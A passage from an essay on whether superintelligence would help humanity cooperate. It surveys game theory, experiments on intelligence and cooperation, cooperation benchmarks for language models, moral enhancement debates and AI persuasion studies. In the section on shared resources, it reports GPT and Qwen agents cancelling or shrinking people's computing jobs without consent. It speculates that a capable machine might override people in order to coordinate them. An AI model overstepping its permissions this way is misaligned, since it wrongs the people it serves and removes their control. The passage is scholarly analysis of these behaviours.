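A defender of superintelligence can reply that the numbers in the example aren't fixed. If an invention cut the cost of each contribution from 10 to less than 3, while each still did 30 worth of good, every country would gain by contributing even if no other country did, so there would be no dilemma. Cheaper substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals worked partly this way.

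Better monitoring would help too. The calculation above assumed that everyone notices a refusal, but countries can often cheat in secret. If the others notice a refusal only with probability $q$, the condition for paying becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{7}{7 + 20q}$$

| Chance that others notice a refusal | Chance of another round that makes paying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 78% |

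A machine that compared satellite images, trade records and factory output might raise $q$, the chance of detection, from 10 to 50 percent, and countries that are much less patient could then cooperate. But cheats might also use machines to hide what they do, and if hiding improves as fast as detection, $q$ will stay the same.

Intelligence might also help countries make promises that others can believe. Suppose each country hands its 10 to a trusted agent, who spends the money only if all ten have paid and otherwise returns it. A country that stays out now gets 0 instead of 27, so it does better by joining, even without fines or repeated rounds. But any single country can hold out for a bribe. If the agent needs only eight payers, no single country can block the deal, but the ten will quarrel over which two get to stay out and net 24 while the rest net 14. A clever designer could search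 through many such schemes for one that suits the countries. It would be much harder to find an agent whom all ten trust, or to stop a new government from cancelling the promise.

Finally, some players refuse because they count this year's gain of 7 and neglect the 20 a year they stand to lose. More intelligent players may be less likely to make that mistake, and researchers have tested this idea on people.

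### Groups sorted by intelligence

The best test is in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). Its experiments involved 792 students at the University of Warwick. On the first day, the students took tests that included Raven's matrices, visual puzzles often used to measure reasoning. Two days later they played repeated games, usually for 45 minutes. In the main experiments, the researchers had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them. Each student played only with members of the same group, with a new anonymous partner for each repeated game. When the researchers asked about 100 of the students how they thought the sorting had worked, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

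The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the partner with 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner. A player who defected on a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 points immediately but risked losing 23 points in every later round.

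Both groups started out cooperating at similar rates. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring one. The rules were the same for both, so a defender of superintelligence needs this kind of effect, in which better thinking also produces more agreement.

Proto and colleagues attribute most of the gap in cooperation to lapses by the lower-scoring students, who were more likely to switch to defection after a round in which both players had cooperated. Psychologists call a related failure "goal neglect", in which people know a rule and can even state it but forget to apply it. A lapse leads the partner to defect in turn, so a small difference in reliability grows into a large difference in cooperation. The higher-scoring students were also at least as quick to punish a defection, which taught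 their partners not to defect. They don't seem to have been nicer people, since in questionnaires the two groups agreed to about the same extent that they cooperated because it was right or felt good.

If lapses are the cause, the gap should appear only in games where a lapse pays, and the other games confirm this:

| Game | What a player gains at once by breaking the pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
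| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | Higher-scoring group cooperated much more |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | Higher-scoring group compromised more |
| Stag hunt (a joint hunt pays 48 each, hunting alone pays 25) | Nothing, a loss of 23 | No real difference |
| Battle of the sexes (partners do best by taking turns at the better outcome) | Nothing, a loss | No real difference, though the higher-scoring group settled into turns slightly sooner |

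In the last two games, nobody has to resist temptation once the partners have found a good pattern. Students in both groups found one and kept to it. Intelligence made a large difference only where a short-run gain led to a long-run loss.

Higher scores also stopped helping when another round became less likely. When the chance was 50 percent instead of 75 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. By the reasoning used for the ten countries, cooperation should have been possible at any chance above 8 percent. But a player also risks meeting someone who always defects. With these payoffs and a 75 percent chance of another round, cooperating until the partner defects beats always defecting if at least 16 percent of partners do the same. With a 50 percent chance, the share needed is 38 percent. Players therefore have to trust strangers more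 when the game is likely to end sooner, and the higher-scoring players evidently didn't trust them enough.

When Proto and colleagues mixed students of all scores, cooperation rose over time among both the stronger and the weaker reasoners, and their earnings converged. Students in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 14 percent less than those in mixed groups and earned about 3.5 points less per round, while the higher-scoring groups did no better than the mixed ones. The stronger reasoners apparently taught the others to cooperate rather than exploiting them.

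The students in these mixed groups didn't know who was more intelligent, so the result is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would raise the level of cooperation around it. In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because the more intelligent players trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. In the battle of the sexes, when the two outcomes were worth fairly similar amounts, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, and players coordinated less. When the outcomes were more unequal, the more intelligent players gave way instead.

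Disclosure therefore doesn't always make the cleverer side more aggressive. But everyone would know that a superintelligence was cleverer than they were. If it reasoned as these students did, it might expect people to lapse and decide not to rely on them. People might also distrust it, which this experiment didn't test. Students at one university differ from each other far less than they would from a superintelligence, and a game with one stranger is much simpler than negotiating a treaty among ten governments.

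### Reasoning models that refuse to share

With language models, researchers can give the same game to a simpler system and a more capable one. The first results went against the idea that intelligence helps. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single round of a four-player public goods game in which contributions doubled in value. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while its o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, contributed in only 20. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through five or six steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent.

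They then had the two models play together for ten rounds. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, like the country that refuses to pay. But groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models.

The size of the effect varied between companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model contributed in only 23 trials, and its reasoning model in none.

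Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language models punish free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens to contribute or keep. They could choose between two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. A member of that group could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people had in an earlier version of the experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

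A third model, o3-mini, contributed more on average as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Yet at high effort the agents earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. They apparently lost more by punishing each other than they gained by cooperating.

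Later work suggests that how a company trains its models affects their cooperation more than how well they reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than size, generation or reasoning ability did. The models differed little in how well they coordinated or thought several moves ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This fits de Villiers-Botha's point that intelligence has separate dimensions. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in comparable one-round games. Across several generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models. Anthropic's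 most capable models cooperated more than its cheaper ones.

Average cooperation rates can hide very different strategies. When the models Affonso tested knew that a game would last ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini reasoned better by the standards of game theory, but a partner could rely on it only while more rounds remained.

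Remembering more of the past does not guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when given one past round and 25 percent when given 80. Five other models, including a larger version of the same model, stayed at or near 100 percent.

Steady cooperation can also be a habit that has little to do with the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game designed to study how groups make decisions about preventing climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability $p$. When $p$ is below one half, the group does best on average by contributing nothing, because reaching the target costs more than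 the expected loss from the catastrophe. Above one half, it does best by reaching the target exactly, for example with 20 from each player.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind companies might use to run many agents cheaply. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and they were giving money away. Several correctly identified which choice paid better at a given risk but kept contributing as before. Their groups' apparent success at cooperating is therefore not evidence that they were responding to the danger.

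The habit was also fragile. In mixed groups where the others contributed exactly their fair share, one model that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target. When successful models spread by imitation, the outcome depended on the size of the population. In a population of six, the model that contributed least took over because it always earned more than its neighbours. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, an exact fair-sharer did best when the risk was moderate or high. The great powers that would have to agree on AI are closer in number to six than to 30, so the first result is probably more relevant.

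### One agent for everyone, or one each

In most of these games, a player gains by letting the others down. Groups of capable agents can also fail when their users' wishes conflict only mildly and a sensible compromise is available. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in which several people shared something scarce. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing, programmers a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients a fully booked clinic, and friends a food order or a trip. In each scenario, the study compared one AI agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person, that could send messages. The five models tested could easily handle the individual requests.

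The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 were as follows.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

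In all three settings, a team of agents using the stronger model did worse than a single agent using the weaker model to serve everybody, though only slightly in two of them. For the food orders and trips, a single agent met an individual person's request about twice as often as a team did. How people organised the agents mattered at least as much as the difference in ability between the two models.

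Lack of information was often a minor part of the problem. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent fully understood the patient's urgency in 80 percent of the Opus 5 teams' failures, and the agent handling the case had all the facts in 57 percent. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. In the computing scenarios, agents were more likely to do nothing in larger teams. During the night, 66 percent of agents in four-agent Sonnet 5 teams took some action, compared with 10 percent in sixteen-agent teams.

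More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time when agents could read shared patient notes but not message each other, against 69.5 percent on comparable runs with messaging. In the shared orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message already sent to it.

Simple rules recovered much of the lost performance. Three instructions, mainly to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, raised the clinic teams' performance to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5, better than a single agent without those instructions. Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 percent of failed Opus 5 orders, while simply trying again fixed 45.5 percent. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped. In the computing scenarios, however, teams of four and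 eight did better than a single agent when a team leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first. The right rule depended on what had gone wrong, and finding it took a good deal of diagnosis.

A single agent usually beat an uninstructed team, but the people in the experiment had no say in whether to share an agent. The result therefore doesn't show that one machine should serve all countries, as a defender of superintelligence might conclude. Ten countries would first have to agree on whose machine to use and to accept its decisions when it put them last. In the code queue, teams reached 97 percent of the best possible value once a leader announced an order of priority and dropped the last request in it. That result required one programmer's work to miss the deadline, and a country in the same position could withdraw.

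In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents imposed their own solutions by cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A very capable machine might likewise find that overriding people is the quickest way to coordinate them, and it might wrong those people even if it were right that the total result improved.

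### When intelligence helps

Whether intelligence helps or harms cooperation seems to depend mostly on whether players can hold each other to their promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model was told to maximise its own points, under one of several arrangements that people use to sustain cooperation. With repetition, the same players met again. With reputation, they met new partners who could see their record. A mediator could choose for any players who delegated their choice to it. A contract made players pay each other depending on what they did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

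The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 percent is what players get if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows earnings after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

| Arrangement | Six models in equal numbers | After the successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation (two versions) | 23% and 32% | not tested |
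| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement to support cooperation, competition reduced it, because the other models drove out GPT-4o, the oldest model and the only one that often cooperated. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the same competitive pressure produced almost complete cooperation, because the models that did best for themselves were those that could use the arrangement. GPT-4o again did worst under all three, this time because it handled them badly. Greater skill in pursuing one's own interest therefore reduced cooperation when there was no such arrangement and increased it when there was.

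Even good rules didn't guarantee success. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each make full cooperation a stable outcome among purely selfish players. Where an arrangement depends on further rounds, the chance of another round must be high enough. But universal defection is also stable, and the models did poorly under reputation even though perfect results were theoretically possible.

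In the experiment, the software also enforced any contract the models voted for, so none of them could refuse to pay. Countries have no such automatic enforcement. They would have to set up courts, inspectors or shared funds, and each would prefer that the others pay for them. This is another public goods problem, which countries would have to solve before they could enforce the contract. A superintelligence could draft a better contract, but countries would still need a reason to sign it and a way to enforce it.

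People who build AI have noticed the same difficulty. Demis Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that rules to control AI would work only if most nations agreed to them. He said such agreement seemed very hard to reach and that the record on climate "doesn't bode well". At the Paris summit where he was speaking, the United States and Britain declined to sign a nonbinding statement on AI safety.

The students and the models both cooperated best when they expected to need each other again. Countries that trade, share a climate and expect to do so for decades are in that position, and better advisers could well help them agree on terms and keep to them. But in a race to build a superintelligence, each country may believe that the winner will never again need the losers' cooperation. The race would then resemble the tenth round of Affonso's games, and a cleverer adviser might only recommend defection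 sooner.

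## The view that values and will are the limit

Free-riding can wreck a deal even when every country involved has settled aims and would gain from it. Other critics think the problem is the aims themselves. If they are right, a machine that helps people get what they want might do nothing to solve it.

These critics make three different complaints. One is that people know what to do about a danger but don't care enough to do it. Another is that people want incompatible things, so any response leaves somebody without what they want. The last is that people lack the wisdom to choose good ends. Greater intelligence might help with some of these problems but not others.

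### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Friedman (2026), a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, argues in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* that technology companies treat climate change as an information problem when it is "a willpower problem". He imagines a conversation in 2035, after people have spent $15 trillion on building a superintelligence. When they ask it for a plan for longer and more prosperous lives, it tells them to stop burning fossil fuels, which will take more than $6 trillion of investment a year. It adds that they have had this plan since the early 2020s and that it is "simply reading your own research back to you." Meanwhile, powering its data centres has made the task harder.

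Physics World's *Is our embrace of AI naive* similarly holds that people have known all the solutions for decades. But these range from phasing out fossil fuels to ending the economy's dependence on growth, which many people who accept the science would oppose. Some of the apparent lack of will may therefore be disagreement about goals.

Friedman's own examples also suggest that willpower is not the limit. He praises Singapore's carbon tax, China's long-distance power lines and Uruguay's almost wholly renewable grid, and he blames the "calcified state" of American politics for the lack of anything similar in the United States. Uruguay probably built its grid because its institutions or circumstances made the right choice easier, not because Uruguayans have stronger wills than Americans.

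The amount of will a response needs also depends on its price. Suppose voters would each pay $100 a year to deal with a danger, but the response costs $150 each. The gap would close if voters became willing to pay $50 more or if somebody cut the cost by $50. Research can cut the cost, so intelligence can still help when will really is short. Friedman answers that even nuclear fusion would not undo the damage once the planet has passed certain tipping points. That is a good reason not to wait for a superintelligence, but it concerns timing rather than will.

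Some supporters of superintelligence make nearly the same diagnosis. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months*, they argue that society isn't organised to solve problems such as climate change and should therefore bet on AI. As with obstructive institutions, the bet can succeed only if AI makes the response much easier to accept or acts without society's consent. Acting without consent would overrule people's will without strengthening it.

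### Old emotions and the wisdom gap

In 2009 the biologists E. O. Wilson and James Watson appeared together at Harvard. The moderator asked whether people would solve the crises of the next hundred years. "Yes, if we are honest and smart," Wilson replied, according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*. He then said humanity's real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology."

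Wilson complained about emotions and institutions, and he listed being smart as part of the cure, so his remark gives less support than it seems to for the view that the human brain is out of date. He also thought people were in a precarious position until they had answered, rationally, where they come from and where they are going. The New Atlantis' *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* describes the hope behind this, that people who know how morality evolved can spot their Stone Age leanings and build an ethics for modern problems. Such knowledge might well help people notice a bias, but it can't show them which leanings to keep, since love of one's children and distrust of strangers both have an evolutionary history.

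The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns for less harmful technology, borrows Wilson's language in describing a "wisdom gap" between the growing complexity of the world's problems and "our ability to make sense of it all". A machine that explained complicated problems clearly would narrow this gap, even if people used the explanations to do something cruel. The group also calls the world's biggest problems coordination problems. The term therefore covers a limit on understanding and a failure to act together, but has little to do with choosing good ends.

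Tristan Harris, who co-founded the group, comes closer to the ordinary meaning of wisdom in an interview with Frueh (2023), *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*. He says that power needs matching responsibility, awareness and wisdom. But he says AI companies lack wisdom because they have no incentive for it while each fears losing a race to the others. Even very wise people could be stuck in such a race. His remedies are to slow the technology or speed up government, and he hopes language models can find policies that opposing groups would both accept. Models used this way would serve people's existing ends.

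Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", but this does not settle whether a superintelligence would have good goals. If wisdom means only good judgement about how to reach a goal, a superintelligence could have it and still have bad goals. If wisdom also means having good goals, nobody could call a machine superintelligent until they had checked its goals, however capable it was in other ways.

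### The case for moral enhancement

The most developed argument that motives are the limit comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and the papers around it. They want moral enhancement, which means changing people's motives, by education or by biological means, so that they act better. Drawing on Persson and Savulescu (2011), *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, and on the five claims that they first published in 2008, one can set out the argument like this:

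1. It is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Science puts the power to harm millions into more and more hands.
3. In a population of billions, somebody will want to use that power.
4. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care too little about strangers and the distant future.
5. Cognitive enhancement, which raises thinking ability, speeds up science and so adds to the danger unless people's motives also improve.

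Persson and Savulescu support the first step with an everyday example. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They also compare a life to a house of cards, because it depends on many conditions and removing any one of them ends it. Software is vulnerable in the same way, since an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender has left open.

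The second and third steps depend on how many people have access and how likely each is to attack. Suppose that $N$ people could each release a deadly virus, and that each has a chance $p$ of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

With invented numbers, this gives:

| People with access | Chance that each attacks in a year | Chance of at least one attack |
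|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 39% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% |

The danger grows quickly with access even though hardly anyone is malicious. Halving everyone's malice only lowers the risk from 63 to 39 percent, and cutting malice tenfold reduces the risk no more than cutting access tenfold. Governments have some experience of restricting access to plutonium and dangerous germs, but nobody knows how to make a population ten times less malicious. Any treatment that could do this would also have to reach the people least likely to volunteer for it. Persson and Savulescu recognized this in 2008 and concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

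For the fourth step, Persson and Savulescu point out that people have improved morally far less since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates than their technology has. But a figure they quote from the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that ordinary methods have worked better than this implies. If the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. Human biology can't have changed much in the meantime, so institutions, education and prosperity probably account for most of the difference. Persson and Savulescu reply that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth, so a falling death rate from war may not be enough.

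They don't want to stop cognitive enhancement. They say faster science is worse "in one respect", but that people may need it to find biological treatments in time, and they admit that such treatments are a long way off. The argument applies at least as strongly to superintelligence as to cleverer people. They list AI among the technologies that could put mass destruction within reach of many, and an obedient machine would increase the power of whoever controlled it, including the rare person who wanted to do harm.

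### Harris and the freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris thinks nearly all of this is mistaken. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010), he disputes the first step with the case of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a bomber in 2009 and probably saved 290 people within minutes. He adds that vaccines keep saving lives every year after they are invented. Persson and Savulescu answer that a rescuer needs a threat to avert, which is rare, whereas chances to kill are common. They also note that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide campaign, while spreading it would take far less time and knowledge. They seem right about most cases, although the balance between killing and saving varies with the technology, and better defences can change it.

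In his best-known objection, Harris argues that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, doing good would no longer be a choice and there would be no virtue in it. Milton's God describes this freedom in *Paradise Lost* when he says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they choose, then a treatment doesn't take away someone's freedom by leading them to choose as a very good person already does. If freedom instead requires that causes leave the choice open, then no treatment could fully determine it. This reply works quite well for the choices people make after treatment, but it doesn't cover the choice to refuse treatment, which a compulsory programme would remove.

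Harris also doubts that a treatment could change only the attitudes it was meant to change. A treatment that weakened aversion to people of another race might also weaken aversion to torturers, which decent people need. Experiments that stimulate the brain from outside the skull give this worry some support. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that treatment is unlikely to improve all moral decisions and would more probably shift only some of them. That makes moral enhancement less of a threat to freedom, but also a weaker protection against catastrophe.

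The objection that matters most for superintelligence is that moral enhancement is unnecessary. Harris thinks that racism rests largely on false beliefs, and that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it. Better thinking would also guard against asteroids, new diseases and incompetence, which the astronomer Martin Rees considers a danger alongside malice. Harris expects cognitive enhancement to speed up people's ability to deal with "literally anything", which is close to what Good hoped for from his machine.

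Persson and Savulescu accept that enlightenment helps but doubt that it is enough. They point to the hatred that flared up in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and they suspect that much present tolerance is a façade. They also cite Harris's own remark that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should as evidence against his view, since people who fail in this way already have the knowledge. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, adds that temptation can keep people from using their capacity to act morally.

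Harris later moved some way towards Persson and Savulescu's view. In *How to Be Good* (2016), he wrote that he had no antipathy to moral enhancement as such, but he still held that weakness of will calls for something like "stiffening the sinews", not more sympathy. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that stiffening the sinews presumably means strengthening motivation, which is what they had proposed. They argue convincingly that people can know what is right without being motivated to do it. It is much less clear that a biological treatment would do more than laws, habits or cheaper ways of doing the right thing to help people act on what they know.

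### Do better reasoners agree more?

Harris's confidence in thinking assumes that people who reason well will accept unwelcome facts. A well-known experiment suggested that they use their skill to avoid them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed some of them made-up results from a trial of a skin cream:

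| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 percent of those who used the cream got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, so the users did worse. Many people decide that the cream works because they see that 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study on whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the right answer pleased liberals in some cases and conservatives in others.

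Most people got the answer wrong. When the question was about a skin cream, the most numerate people did best, whatever their politics. When it was about a gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer fit a person's politics. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points.

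Kahan and colleagues explain this by incentives. One voter's opinion about guns changes no policy, but a voter who disagrees with their friends about guns can lose them. It can therefore make sense for an individual to believe what the group believes, even though everyone suffers when whole groups do so. They stress that few factual questions become tests of group loyalty. Americans don't split along party lines over antibiotics, for example. If this explanation is right, greater intelligence would help least with the most disputed technologies.

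Later studies have mostly confirmed the bias, but not the finding that it is stronger in more numerate people. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and found that people favoured answers that suited their views, but the numerate were no more polarised than anyone else. The strongest test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five disputed topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by the same amount whether or not the result suited them. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

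The claim that clever people reason their way further from the truth now looks weak. Better reasoning seems to make people on both sides of a dispute more accurate, but it leaves the gap between the sides about the same size.

Doing part of the calculation for people may narrow that gap. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. An AI adviser could calculate such percentages for anyone. However, the participants had little reason to ask who chose the data, whereas people in a real dispute can ask that and also who programmed the adviser.

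### Arguing with a machine

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to change their minds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

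The dialogues took about eight minutes and reduced belief in the theory by roughly 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. More than a quarter of the participants fell below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. People who think nobody changes their mind about such things had expected a much smaller effect. However, most participants still believed the theory to some degree, and they had agreed to a conversation that many believers might avoid.

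The follow-ups help explain why it worked. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the AI's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when they told it to persuade without facts and evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People seem to have lacked good answers to their particular reasons for believing, and few human debunkers have the knowledge or patience to supply them. This research is probably the best evidence that a more capable mind can persuade people who seem immovable.

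In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (January 2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did almost the same. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Truth therefore has an advantage when whoever runs the AI requires it to be truthful, but the AI's ability to persuade does not guarantee that advantage by itself.

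### Whose values would a superintelligence serve?

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a rash got better or whether a government staged an attack. But disputes about technology often continue after people agree on the facts because, as Kahan and colleagues say, deciding what to do still requires value judgements. Even a more capable machine has to follow somebody's judgements.

Persson and Savulescu ran into this problem with their God Machine thought experiment. The machine is a computer that reads everyone's mind and changes the decision of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape, but leaves lesser wrongs alone. Harris asked who would review or challenge its decisions. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could add or remove borderline acts. But the machine would also stop the assembly's members from legalising the torture of innocent people or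 banning acts that should always be allowed. Somebody would have to decide which acts to permanently forbid and which to permanently allow before the machine was switched on, and no later majority could correct a mistake. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but designers of a superintelligence would face the same choice between fixing its values and letting people revise them.

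Letting the machine follow the majority doesn't always give an answer. Suppose a country has three equally large groups, which rank the possible rules on editing the genes of embryos as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Ban it | Allow it for disease | Allow it freely | Nobody should design people |
| Medical | Allow it for disease | Allow it freely | Ban it | Preventing illness comes first |
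| Anti-official | Allow it freely | Ban it | Allow it for disease | Officials shouldn't decide what counts as a disease |

Of three groups, two prefer banning gene editing to allowing it only for disease, two prefer allowing it only for disease to allowing it freely, and two prefer allowing it freely to banning it. Whichever policy the machine picks, a majority would prefer another, even though nobody has made a mistake about genetics.

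In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on voting rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options. If a rule produces a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, it must copy one person's ranking. Greater intelligence can't change this result, though more intelligent people could design a rule that uses more information than rankings, such as how strongly each person feels. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh one person's feelings against another's, which is a further value judgement.

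A machine could still do a lot for people who want different things. Some disputes about ends turn out to be about facts. A person who opposes gene editing only because it seems unsafe may change sides if better evidence shows it is safe, while one who thinks it wrong to design a child won't. A machine could also find trades that need no agreement on ends. Suppose winning on gene editing is worth 9 to one group and 1 to another, and the values are reversed for land use. Tossing a coin for each issue gives each group 5 on average, but letting each decide the issue it cares about more gives each 9. No such trade exists if both groups care about the same issue above all else, and people often refuse payment for giving up something they hold sacred.

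Philosophers disagree about whether some moral claims are simply true, so that a greater intellect could discover them as it discovers theorems. Even if some are, there are no agreed rules for checking them like the rules mathematicians use to check proofs. Someone who disliked a machine's moral discovery would have no agreed way to tell it from a mistake, or from the preferences of the company that built the machine.

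## The view that human capacity can be raised without superintelligence

Someone can agree with Good that people are short of thinking power and still reject his remedy, which is to build a mind greater than any human one. On this view, human cognitive limits may well be a binding constraint, at least for some technologies, but people have cheaper and safer ways to ease the shortage.

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out this position in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. He wrote that population and output were growing quickly, but that the complexity of people's problems was growing faster still and solutions were becoming more urgent. Yet he thought that what a person could achieve intellectually had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited".

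Engelbart argued that nobody tackles a complex problem with the brain alone. People use tools, a language that divides the world into concepts, methods for organising their work, and training in all of these. A person can take only small steps in understanding, but a good method breaks a large problem into steps of that size. Engelbart therefore wanted engineers to improve the whole system of a trained person and their aids, and he expected each improvement to lead to others.

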